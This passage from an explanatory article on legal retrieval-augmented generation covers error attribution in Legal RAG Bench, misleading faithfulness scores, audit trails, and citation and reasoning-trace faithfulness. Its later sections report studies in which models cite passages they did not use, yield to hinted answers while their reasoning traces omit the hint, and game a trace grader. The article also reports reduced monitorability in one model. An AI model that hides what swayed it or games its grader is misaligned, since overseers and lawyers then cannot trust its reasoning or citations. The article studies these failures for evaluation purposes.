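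A similar score, "faithfulness", can be even more misleading. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions, and also ran the questions with no retrieved passages. The faithfulness score was between 0.893 and 0.902 for the five search methods, but 0.978 with no passages.

Bal and Puhan explain that their software lowers the score when an answer contradicts the passages, which can't happen when there are no passages. So this version of "faithfulness" does not measure groundedness. Without passages, a separate score for how well the answers addressed the questions fell from about 0.7 to 0.29, so anyone comparing the two scores would have noticed the problem.

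### How Legal RAG Bench assigns blame

*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the two kinds of failure in law. Butler and Butler took 4,876 passages from the Criminal Charge Book, a guide to criminal law and procedure from the Judicial College of Victoria in Australia. They picked passages at random and wrote 100 questions, each of which needed one particular passage to answer. They worded the questions as differently from the passages as they could, so that matching words would not reveal the passage. Each question has a full reference answer.

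They crossed three embedding models, which do the retrieving, with two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This gave six systems that were otherwise identical. For every question and system they recorded three yes-or-no signals:

- Correctness (*c*) is 1 if the answer entails the reference answer.
- Groundedness (*g*) is 1 if the retrieved passages support the answer, whether or not they are relevant.
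- Retrieval accuracy (*r*) is 1 if the search returned the passage that the question was written around.

Their rules for errors check groundedness first:

1. If *g* = 0, the error is a hallucination, even if the answer is correct.
2. If *g* = 1, *c* = 0 and *r* = 0, it is a retrieval error.
3. If *g* = 1, *c* = 0 and *r* = 1, it is a reasoning error.

A grounded and correct answer has no error, even if the search missed the expected passage, because another passage may have contained the same information.

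Here is how the rules would apply to the veteran's question, if Rule 4(a)(1)(B) were the expected passage:

| What happens | *c* | *g* | *r* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds only paragraph (A), and the model reports that the general deadline is 30 days. | 0 | 1 | 0 | Retrieval error |
| The search finds both paragraphs, and the model still reports only the general deadline. | 0 | 1 | 1 | Reasoning error |
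| The search finds only paragraph (A), and the model writes "60 days" from its training. | 1 | 0 | 0 | Hallucination |
| The search misses paragraph (B) but finds a guide that explains the 60-day rule, and the model uses it. | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

Butler and Butler use "hallucination" differently from the Stanford audit. The Stanford researchers would have counted a wrong answer as hallucinated even if a retrieved passage supported it, whereas Butler and Butler would call it a retrieval or reasoning error.

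### What changing each part did

These were the results for the six systems:

| Language model | Embedding model | Correct | Grounded | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kanon 2 Embedder | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text Embedding 3 Large | 77% | 96% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Embedding 001 | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | Kanon 2 Embedder | 93% | 97% | 86% |
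| GPT-5.2 | Text Embedding 3 Large | 76% | 87% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Embedding 001 | 73% | 82% | 53% |

Average correctness across the two language models ranged from 74% with Gemini Embedding 001 to 94% with Kanon 2 Embedder. The two language models differed by only 1.6 points when averaged over the three embedding models.

Butler and Butler also fitted a statistical model to check whether these differences could be chance:

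*y* = question + embedding model + language model + interaction + error

Here *y* is one of the signals, such as correctness. The question term accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, and the interaction term accounts for an embedding model working unusually well with one language model. The embedding model had a statistically significant effect on correctness (p < 0.001), but the language model did not (p = 0.50).

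Groundedness followed a different pattern. With the two weaker embedding models, GPT-5.2's answers were grounded 9 or 10 points less often than Gemini's. With Kanon 2, its answers were grounded slightly more often than Gemini's, though that difference could be due to chance. An engineer who tested the two language models with only one embedding model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which was more likely to invent things.

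The second row of the table shows why groundedness alone is a poor guide. Of the system's 100 answers, 96 were grounded but 23 were wrong. Only four were ungrounded, so at least 19 of the wrong answers were grounded.

### Why averages are not enough

The last row is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how many of the grounded answers were wrong. Of the 100 answers from GPT-5.2 with Gemini Embedding 001, 73 were right and 82 were grounded.

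The number of answers that were grounded but wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 27. It is 27 − 18 = 9 if all 18 ungrounded answers were wrong, and 27 if all 18 were right.

An engineer would respond differently to the two extremes. In the first, the model made something up in two thirds of the wrong answers, so trying another model makes sense. In the second, every wrong answer involved a missing or misread passage, and none came from the model making something up.

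Adding the average retrieval accuracy doesn't settle this either. The search missed the expected passage for 47 questions, and those misses could in principle include every wrong answer or none of them. Settling it requires recording the three signals for each question and counting how often each combination occurs. Butler and Butler did this and released their data and results so that others can check them.

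*Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) illustrates what can happen without that record. Kim and Lee tested 12 combinations of search method, re-ranker and language model on 1,039 legal questions that members of the public had sent to Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance, using the ministry's replies as reference answers. An LLM judge attributed about 72% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to misinterpretation of the law and about 27% to retrieval.

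But for more than half of all the questions, none of the provisions that the ministry's experts cited were among the first 200 search results, and the model received only the top 20 after re-ranking. Retrieval therefore probably caused more than a quarter of the errors. The judge had the question and the two answers but not the search results, so it couldn't check whether retrieval had failed. An answer that applies the wrong law because the right one wasn't retrieved can look like a misinterpretation.

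### Weaknesses in the test

Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 Embedder and sponsored the benchmark, and they disclose this at the end of the paper. The conflict of interest matters because the 20-point difference depends on their own product. The other two embedding models, from OpenAI and Google, were only 2.5 points apart in correctness. Independent researchers should repeat the test, and the public code and data make that fairly easy.

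The small effect of the language model may also be due to the choice of models, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both among the best available. In the ClaimRAG-LAW test on Luxembourg's civil code, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated far more often than GPT-5, even though keyword search supplied the passages to both. So the finding that retrieval matters most is probably true for teams choosing between strong language models, but not for teams considering a cheap one.

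GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own. Butler and Butler put its grading accuracy at 99%, based on an internal review. It didn't obviously favor its own answers, since Gemini scored slightly higher. Still, an outside check by lawyers would be more convincing.

Writing each question around a single passage makes retrieval accuracy easy to measure, but legal questions often need several sources. The veteran's question needs the 60-day rule, something to show that the Department is a federal agency, and the date of the judgment. The expected passage also wasn't always necessary. In the last row of the table, the system answered 73 questions correctly but found the expected passage for only 53, so it answered at least 20 correctly without it. The model may have used another passage or its own training.

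The rule I find hardest to defend, for an engineer's purposes, is the one that puts hallucination first.

If the search misses the right passage and the model fills the gap from its training, the answer counts as a hallucination and the failed search isn't counted. GPT-5.2's ungrounded answers rose from 3 to 13 to 18 out of 100 as the embedding models got worse, so failed searches probably led to many of them. Butler and Butler put groundedness first because nobody can verify an ungrounded answer from its sources, even when it is true. This gives lawyers a good reason to reject the answer but doesn't help engineers find the cause.

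They also conclude that failed retrieval causes most hallucinations in legal products. Their results support this only in part. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 5, 4 and 8 ungrounded answers with the same three embedding models, a much weaker pattern than GPT-5.2's. The tests also used a basic system rather than any product that lawyers use.

### When better retrieval does not improve answers

Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, got a quite different result with a collection of 947 laws, standards and other policy documents about AI. They trained a retriever on questions about these documents, and trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Then they tested the combinations on 300 questions:

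| System | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Mistral, no retrieval | 58.1% |
| Original retriever, original Mistral | 60.5% |
| Trained retriever, original Mistral | 58.0% |
| Original retriever, trained Mistral | 60.1% |
| Trained retriever, trained Mistral | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no retrieval | 77.7% |

The trained retriever did better on some measures, raising mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage) from 0.64 to as much as 0.75. But the answers got slightly worse, and a much larger model with no retrieved documents beat every combination.

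The improvement in retrieval was uneven, though. All three versions of the trained retriever were better than the original at putting one good passage near the top, but they found fewer of the relevant passages in the first 20 results (48% to 51%, compared with 59%). Mathur and colleagues also measured retrieval on only 50 questions. Their results show that a better score on one retrieval measure can come with worse answers, but they don't really show that retrieval is unimportant.

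The examples of failures are more informative. When some questions asked about recent policies that were not in the collection, the retriever returned related but outdated documents, and the model answered confidently from them. For other questions, the retriever returned passages from the wrong country because different countries' policies use similar language.

No retriever can find a document that isn't in the collection. This didn't happen in Legal RAG Bench, because the collection contained the passage for every question. Such a failure would count as a retrieval error under its rules, though the right fix would be to add the document. For example, a legal database last updated in 2010 would return *Brumfield*, the decision that gave 30 days in a tax-summons contempt case, but no later decision that contradicts it.

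Kim and Lee make the stronger claim that finding more of the relevant law can make answers worse by overloading the model. Their evidence for this is weak. They measured how much relevant law was in the first 200 results, and higher values were associated with significantly fewer correct answers in only two of the 12 systems. The model also received 20 passages every time, so having more relevant law in the first 200 results did not give it more text. They have better evidence that good ranking within the top 20 helps, since it was associated with significantly fewer wrong answers in eight of the 12 systems.

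### Explaining a search result

An auditor who knows that paragraph (B) ranked sixth will want to know why. With keyword search, this is fairly easy to explain. A BM25 score is a sum over the words that the question and passage share, so the system can list each matching word with the amount it added. That list is a faithful explanation because the system calculated the score by adding those amounts. Vector search is harder to explain because the thousands of numbers in a vector have no individual meanings that a lawyer could read.

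Researchers have tried to make matching more readable by breaking cases into parts. KELLER, a system that Deng, Mao and Dou (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Legal Case Retrieval via Knowledge-Guided Case Reformulation*, built for Chinese criminal cases, works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the crimes and the articles of law in a case, and the system pairs them up using a database that legal experts built.
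2. The model writes a short summary of the facts behind each crime, called a sub-fact.
3. The system compares every sub-fact in the user's case with every sub-fact in a candidate case, takes the best match for each of the user's, and adds these up.

If *M*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the user's sub-fact *i* and the candidate's sub-fact *j*, the candidate's score is

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ

Suppose the user's case involves robbery and harboring a criminal, and a candidate case involves both too. With invented similarities, the comparison might look like this:

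| | Candidate's robbery | Candidate's harboring |
|---|---|---|
| User's robbery | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| User's harboring | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The score is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, and the user can see which facts produced it. If another candidate closely matched the robbery but had nothing like the harboring, the user would see a low number in the second row.

This readability didn't make the rankings worse. On one of the two test collections, KELLER scored 68.3 on mean average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 62.3 for the best earlier method.

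The table accurately shows how KELLER combined the similarities, but not how good the summaries were. In one drug case, police also found an air gun and 68 bullets. An ordinary language model summary left them out, while KELLER's method gave them their own sub-fact. If KELLER had missed them too, the table would have had no row for the gun, and the user would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

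*Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system, IOT-Match, which picks out sentences instead of writing summaries. The researchers trained it on pairs of Chinese cases in which people had marked the key circumstances, the elements of the crime and the points in dispute. It estimates how closely each sentence in one case corresponds to each sentence in the other. The system treats pairs above a threshold as reasons for a match and the rest as reasons against. A language model then writes an explanation from these sentences, and the system uses both to decide whether the cases match.

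In one labeled example, both defendants had forged identity cards, but one had also got other people to help him cross the border illegally, and his defense disputed that this was a joint crime. Annotators marked the pair as a partial match. A lawyer could use that kind of explanation because it gives her the reason to cite the case and the way an opponent would distinguish it.

Newer systems continue this work. *Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval* (2026) describes NS-LCR, which adds logical rules to neural search. *GLIER* (2026) combines keyword matching with legal terms, such as charges, that a language model generates from the facts. It uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a score, to show which of these signals affect the ranking.

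KELLER, IOT-Match and GLIER all compare one case with another, which is a different task from finding the rule that answers a question. They also explain matches, whereas the veteran's lawyer needs to know about the passage the system left out. An engineer could examine the score for paragraph (B) in the same way, but only if the system kept a record of the passages it didn't select.

### Different databases return different cases

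A lawyer can get some idea of what a search missed by running it in another database. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, did this with six legal databases, including Westlaw and Lexis Advance. According to Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *mysterious search algorithms* (2023), she ran 50 searches and compared the top ten results. She limited the searches by jurisdiction so that each database would search roughly the same cases.

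On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database, and about 7% appeared in all six. About 67% of Westlaw's results and 57% of Lexis Advance's were relevant, compared with around 40% for the other four.

Mart attributes the differences to the engineers' choices, such as how many of the search words a case must contain, how close together they must be, and which synonyms the system adds. The companies treated these choices as trade secrets. She argues that they could describe in general terms what their systems are designed to favor without revealing those secrets, and that researchers should search more than one database in the meantime.

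These figures are old, and the products have changed a lot since. A different list also isn't necessarily worse, because many cases can support the same point. But if similar variation remains, two AI tools with the same language model could base their answers on mostly different cases, and a lawyer who saw only one answer would not know it.

### What an audit trail should store

To find out what went wrong, or to run a question again, someone needs a record of each step. For the veteran's question, it would need to include at least the following:

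| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The question, and every search query the system made from it | Whether the system searched for "federal agency" or only for "Department of Veterans Affairs" |
| Filters for court, date and type of document | Whether a filter for case law excluded the federal rules |
| The date and settings of the index | Whether the collection held the current Rule 4, and where the system split it |
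| The ranked passages and their scores, including those it dropped | Whether paragraph (B) came sixth when the system kept five |
| The full prompt | Whether paragraph (B) reached the model, and with what instructions |
| The model's version and settings | Which model wrote "30 days" |
| Each tool call and its result | Whether a research agent followed the words "except as provided in" |
| The answer and the results of any checks | What the lawyer saw |

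Bal and Puhan kept a good small-scale version of this record. They gave their experiment a run number and published the dated version of the model, the exact prompt, the number of passages, and the random seed, which determines the software's random choices. Before using the index, their program also checks that it was built with the expected embedding model and passage size.

Even with good records, running a question again may not produce the same answer. Jurkevicius and Hsu generated each report three times from the same evidence and the same retrieved conditions, using a setting that allows the wording to vary. On average, two reports on the same incident shared 84% of the conditions that either one cited. An audit trail therefore has to keep the original answer, because a second run can't reliably recreate it.

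Donabauer and Kruschwitz (2025), in *A Reproducibility Study of Graph-Based Legal Case Retrieval*, had similar trouble with CaseLink, a published method for finding related cases. Even with the original code and data, they needed help from CaseLink's creators to run it, and their results differed considerably from the published ones. They also replaced GPT-3.5, which CaseLink used to summarize cases, with an open model, because researchers who depend on a company's closed model may not be able to repeat their work later. The open model did better on two of the three datasets. A law firm using a commercial product can't swap the model inside it or keep an old version running.

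Vendors' public statements cover only part of the table. LexisNexis has named some of the factors in its rankings, such as a case's date and its treatment in Shepard's, but a lawyer can't tell from a list of factors how they affected her search. The log that Thomson Reuters promises for its research agent would include the search queries and at least some of the passages, but might not include the passages the agent dropped, the index date, the prompt or the model version. Both companies may keep far more than they show customers.

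When a lawyer asks a new question, nobody can calculate correctness or retrieval accuracy, because those measures require a known answer and a known passage. A full record would still be useful. Once the lawyer discovers that the deadline is 60 days and that paragraph (B) says so, the engineers can look for paragraph (B) in the stored results. If it is missing from the prompt, they can add it and run the question again several times. If the model now usually writes "60 days", they have good evidence that the missing passage caused the mistake.

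If the prompt included paragraph (B), the search worked and the model made the error. An auditor can't tell from the stored prompt whether the model ignored the paragraph, failed to recognize the Department as "a United States agency", or repeated a 30-day rule from its training.

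## The view that an explanation must be true of what the model did

Suppose the tool tells the veteran "60 days" and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(B), and the vendor's records show that paragraph (B) was in the prompt. The search worked and the passage supports the answer. The model may still have produced "60 days" from what it learned in training, and might have given the same answer without any passages.

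On this view, the citation would be false, because a citation shows where a statement came from and this statement came from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues point out that the dictionary meaning of "attribute" is to explain something by indicating a cause. They argue that a model that answers from memory should either cite itself or leave the citation out.

The case for this view is strongest when the law changes. Suppose an amendment cut the period to 45 days and the vendor updated its copy of Rule 4 the same morning. A model that relies on the rule would give the new deadline, but one that relies on memory would write "60 days" and might still cite paragraph (B). A lawyer who had checked the tool's citations for a year and found them all good would have had no warning, because both models would have produced the same text until that morning.

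### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is among those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A reader with access to the retrieved documents can check the first two conditions. The causal condition concerns what happened inside the model, and many audits leave it out, including some with "faithfulness" in the title. *L-MARS* (2025), for example, presents a "citation-faithfulness audit" of a legal question-answering system. The audit labels each proposition by whether its cited source exists and supports the rule the system takes from it. On 100 bar exam questions, repeated searching with a judge model raised the system's citation score (a strict F1) from 0.13 to 0.25, but both scores would be the same whether or not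 the system had used its sources.

Support and use can come apart in either direction, which gives four combinations:

| | The model used the passage | The model did not use the passage |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the statement** | It takes "60 days" from paragraph (B) and cites paragraph (B). | It writes "60 days" from training and cites paragraph (B). |
| **The passage does not support the statement** | It takes "30 days" from paragraph (A), writes "You have 30 days" and cites paragraph (A). | It writes "You have 30 days" from training and cites a dispute between two companies over a 30-day deadline. |

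Both entries in the right-hand column are post-rationalization. A careful reader would catch the one about the two companies, but could not tell by reading that the citation to paragraph (B) is also post-rationalization.

The combination in the bottom left entry appears in Wallat and colleagues' diagram, but by their own definition it can't be a faithful citation, because the passage doesn't support the statement. Yet an engineer would learn from the citation to paragraph (A) exactly where the mistake came from. It seems clearer to ask separately whether the passage supports the statement and whether the model used the passage.

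To make the causal condition testable, Wallat and colleagues name two things that should hold for any faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or arrive at the same statement another way, such as from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

Altering the document only sometimes gives a clear result. If an engineer changes "60 days" to "45 days" in paragraph (B) and the model then writes "45 days", the model is using the passage. If it still writes "60 days", it may never have used the passage, or it may have used the original and relied on memory only once the altered version conflicted with it. Attribution scores, which come from removing passages, have a similar problem. Wallat and colleagues based their experiment on the other requirement,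 that irrelevant additions should not change a citation.

### The planting test

The test plants a few words of the model's own answer in a passage that it didn't cite. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, who repeated the test this September, give an example:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him.
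2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in place of the original one. The article about Ledger is still in the prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the citation has moved. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon.

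The cartoon summary doesn't answer the question, even with the four extra words. A model that looks for matching words would be expected to switch, but not one that cites the passage it relied on.

Wallat and colleagues ran the original test in 2024 on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries that Wikipedia can answer. They planted words in three kinds of passage:

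- **Judged relevant but not cited.** The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time.
- **Already cited for something else.** It did so 55% of the time.
- **Picked at random.** It did so 12% of the time, in 116 of 936 cases.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives 57% as the upper figure for "current attributed RAG systems" in general, but the original test covered one model on one set of questions, and 57% was the highest of three results. It is also the share of planted passages that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that are false. The original paper's wording, "up to 57% of the citations", makes the two easy to confuse.

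### The controlled repeat of September 2026

Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. A model might cite the altered passage for some reason unrelated to the planted words, so they also measured how often it cites that passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

P(cite | planted) is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage when it contains the planted words, and P(cite | control) is the share when the passage doesn't contain them. The difference is the effect of the planted words on how often the model cites the passage.

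They also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training was reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for a good result, here mainly a correct final answer. These are the attributable rates for retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited:

| Question set | Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
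|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

About one cited sentence in seven followed the planted words on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but only about one in 35 did on RAGTruth. RAGTruth's passages come from the web rather than Wikipedia, and its answers are longer, but Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether either difference caused the lower rate. A rate from one collection doesn't describe a model in general.

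Rewarding correct answers didn't improve the citations. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so they rule out a large improvement but not a small one. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, a rise of three points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement makes sense, because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still earns its reward.

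One weakness of this comparison is that the test gave the agents five fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. An agent that could search again might cite differently.

### Why the figures differ so much

Both papers used Natural Questions and planted words in retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited. The result was 57% in one and 14% in the other. The new control doesn't explain the drop, because the control rate was zero in this version of the test and subtracting it changed nothing. The rate was zero because taking the planted words out restores the original prompt exactly, and the researchers had picked the passage because the model didn't cite it the first time.

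Part of the gap exists because the papers counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If none of the excluded cases involved a citation to the altered passage, the original 57% rate would fall to about 36% to 40% over all cases (0.63 × 57% to 0.70 × 57%), which is still far above 14%.

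The rest probably comes from how the two models cite. Command R+ attaches citations to short phrases of two to four tokens and can give one phrase several sources, so it could cite the altered passage alongside the original. Khan and Bhuyan told their model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the original. The planted words also made up the whole cited phrase in the Command R+ study, but only four words of a sentence in Khan and Bhuyan's. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

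The procedure that Cohere recommends for Command R+ may also have encouraged post-rationalization. The model first predicts which documents are relevant, then which ones it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, and then writes it again with them. The researchers planted words in documents that the model had already judged relevant. When a system chooses its sources before writing and adds the citations afterwards, a planted passage has a good chance of being cited.

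How researchers count a hit can matter more than any of this. Khan and Bhuyan also copied words from one sentence of the model's answer into a passage it had already cited for a different sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases (84%), which is a decrease because it had originally cited the passage in all 69. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the figure was 9 of 69 (13%).

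### Whether a moved citation proves the first one false

In the Joker example, the model could have taken Ledger's name from the article about him both times but put the wrong citation number on the sentence the second time. Only the first citation would then be faithful.

Another doubt, which Khan and Bhuyan raise themselves, is that the model may have cited the altered passage as a clumsy way of following instructions. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and planting put some of the answer's words in the altered one. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits. It is weaker when the planted words are a fragment like "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't support any claim.

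An unchanged citation doesn't prove faithfulness either. A model could answer from memory, attach the most suitable passage, and keep citing it no matter how many fragments the researchers planted elsewhere. The true share of false citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14%. The test does show that matching words can determine which passage a model cites, even when a better one is available. That is a good reason not to treat a citation as evidence of where an answer came from.

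Looking inside a model gives some support for this. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured whether this made it more likely to begin a citation or to end the sentence. This technique is called activation patching. The score for each copied value was

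score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

The three terms are the model's preference for beginning a citation after the copying, in the run with the irrelevant document, and in the run with the relevant one. A score of 1 means the copied value fully restored the citation, and a score of 0 means it had no effect.

One important value belonged to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying that value was enough to restore or remove the citation. That value seems to indicate that the same name appears in the document. The values at the answer itself were not among the most important, although one would expect the model to decide there if it cited what it had used. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a citation can come from a process that runs alongside the writing of the answer and relies heavily on matching names.

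If commercial tools work similarly, they might cite a passage that names the Department of Veterans Affairs more readily than Rule 4(a)(1)(B), which doesn't name it. But van Dort and Heuss tested one small model with one document at a time and didn't trace how it produced the answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

### The nearest test on legal questions

All of these experiments used general questions about topics such as films and capital cities. Nobody appears to have published a planting test on legal questions, and the result is hard to predict. Legal documents repeat each other's wording, which gives word matching more chances to fail. But a model may have had little training data on an obscure statute and so depend more on the passage.

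In a legal version, the planted words would have to be a fragment that states nothing, such as "if a federal agency is". If a researcher copied "every party has 60 days" into an unrelated passage, that passage would then state the rule, and citing it would be reasonable.

The closest study so far is *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), published this month. It involves no retrieval. The researchers gave seven open models the facts of a legal dispute, told them to name the authority they relied on, and then swapped that authority for an unrelated one to see whether the verdict changed. For example, they asked whether the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case showed a violation of Article 8 (private and family life), then asked the same about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment).

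The models usually named the right authority, as instructed. But across the human rights cases and a set of U.S. Supreme Court cases, swapping the authority changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time. This result alone proves little, because the correct verdict may be "no violation" under both articles.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the correct answers differ. In one task, models had to decide whether a confidentiality agreement contained a particular obligation. Each model had 12 such cases, and the verdict changed in 50% to 67% of them. A model that always answered correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12.

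Even this gap may come from ordinary mistakes. The models were right about 58% to 77% of the time on this task. If a model gets each question right 70% of the time, independently, its two verdicts will differ when it is right on both or wrong on both:

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

A model that considers the named obligation every time but often misjudges it would produce much the same figures as Sadhu and colleagues found. With only 12 cases per model, the test can't show whether a model misjudges the authority or ignores it.

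In another part of the study, the model read excerpts from U.S. decisions and had to choose the holding of a cited case from five options. Replacing the cited case's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed the model's choice at most 22% of the time. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the excerpt still described the legal issue, and a lawyer who understood it could probably pick the right holding without the name.

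The researchers also checked the models' internal values for signs that a model had settled on a verdict before it first named the authority. They found none. This is some evidence against post-rationalization in its most literal form, but they warn that their method may have been unable to detect an early verdict, since the models nearly always named the authority in their first sentence.

### Reasoning traces leave out what swayed the model

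Many newer models write a reasoning trace, text that sets out the model's steps before or alongside its answer. The veteran's lawyer might read "The Department is a federal agency, so the 60-day period applies" and assume the tool reached its answer that way. But the same model produces the trace, which may be no more faithful than a citation.

Researchers test this with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably swayed it. They then read the trace to see whether it acknowledges the hint:

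acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old. Young ran a similar test this year on 12 open models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and an LLM judge decided that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

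How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a professor's opinion only 53.9%. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was that the model itself had given that answer in an earlier conversation.

The low rates for social pressure are a concern for legal research because lawyers often put their own view in the question, as the veteran did when he asked, "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" A tool might agree because he suggested the number, then write a tidy trace about Rule 4(a)(1)(A) that never mentions his suggestion.

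DeepSeek-R1 went from 39% in the 2025 study to 74.8% in Young's 2026 study, but this doesn't show that traces became much more faithful. Young used more explicit hints and a different judge, and the model may have changed. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) graded the same 10,276 traces in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

The methods' results differed most when the hint was the professor's opinion. One method, which mainly searched for telltale phrases, found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of those traces, while the judge found one in 53.9%. The judge's criterion was whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace that mentions the professor but presents the answer as worked out independently would pass the phrase search and fail the judge's test.

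A lawyer who sees only the final answer would miss most of the signs of the hint that appear in the trace. Using a rough keyword count, Young found such signs in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

A model can also settle on an answer early and then keep writing its reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that found this using models' internal values. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability, or how well people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

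A hint test shows that a trace is incomplete when the trace omits a hint that changed the answer. Passing the test doesn't show that the trace is complete, because a trace that mentions the hint may still omit other factors that affected the answer.

### When a search agent's trace departs from its work

A research agent produces a longer trace, alternating between reasoning, search queries and retrieved text before it reaches an answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether each search followed from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search used what the search had found, and whether the final answer followed from the last piece of reasoning.

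They tested several agents, including Search-R1 and ReSearch. These are some of the results on Natural Questions:

| Agent | Correct answers | Searches follow from reasoning | Reasoning uses retrieved text | Answer appears in last reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 93.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 48.8% | 90.6% | 24.1% | 3.2% |
| ReSearch (base version) | 39.6% | 86.9% | 70.7% | 87.7% |
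| DeSA-7B | 46.8% | 62.7% | 25.5% | 57.5% |

The most accurate agent in the table, the version of Search-R1 that also earned a reward for correct formatting, had the worst trace. It often went from one search to the next without discussing what it had found, and it tended to keep searching until it reached the maximum number of searches and had to answer. Someone reading the trace would see a series of sensible queries and then an answer with no apparent basis.

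Xu and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with an extra reward for reasoning that used the retrieved text. Across seven question sets, the share of reasoning that used the text rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and the share of correct answers rose slightly, from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training, the traces scored even higher but accuracy was lower, and they suspect that the agent had learned to produce traces that the grader would score highly.

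The three measures, all called faithfulness, measure consistency. Each uses an LLM judge, an entailment model or a text search to compare one part of the trace with another, which can't show what caused the answer. A model could write a consistent trace that had no effect on its answer. Inconsistency is more informative, because if the answer appears nowhere in the reasoning, the reasoning can't be a full account of how the agent reached it.

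A consistent trace can also end in a bad citation. Khan and Bhuyan note that an agent might describe its searches accurately and still attach the wrong passage to its answer.

### Steps that a product narrates and steps that it logs

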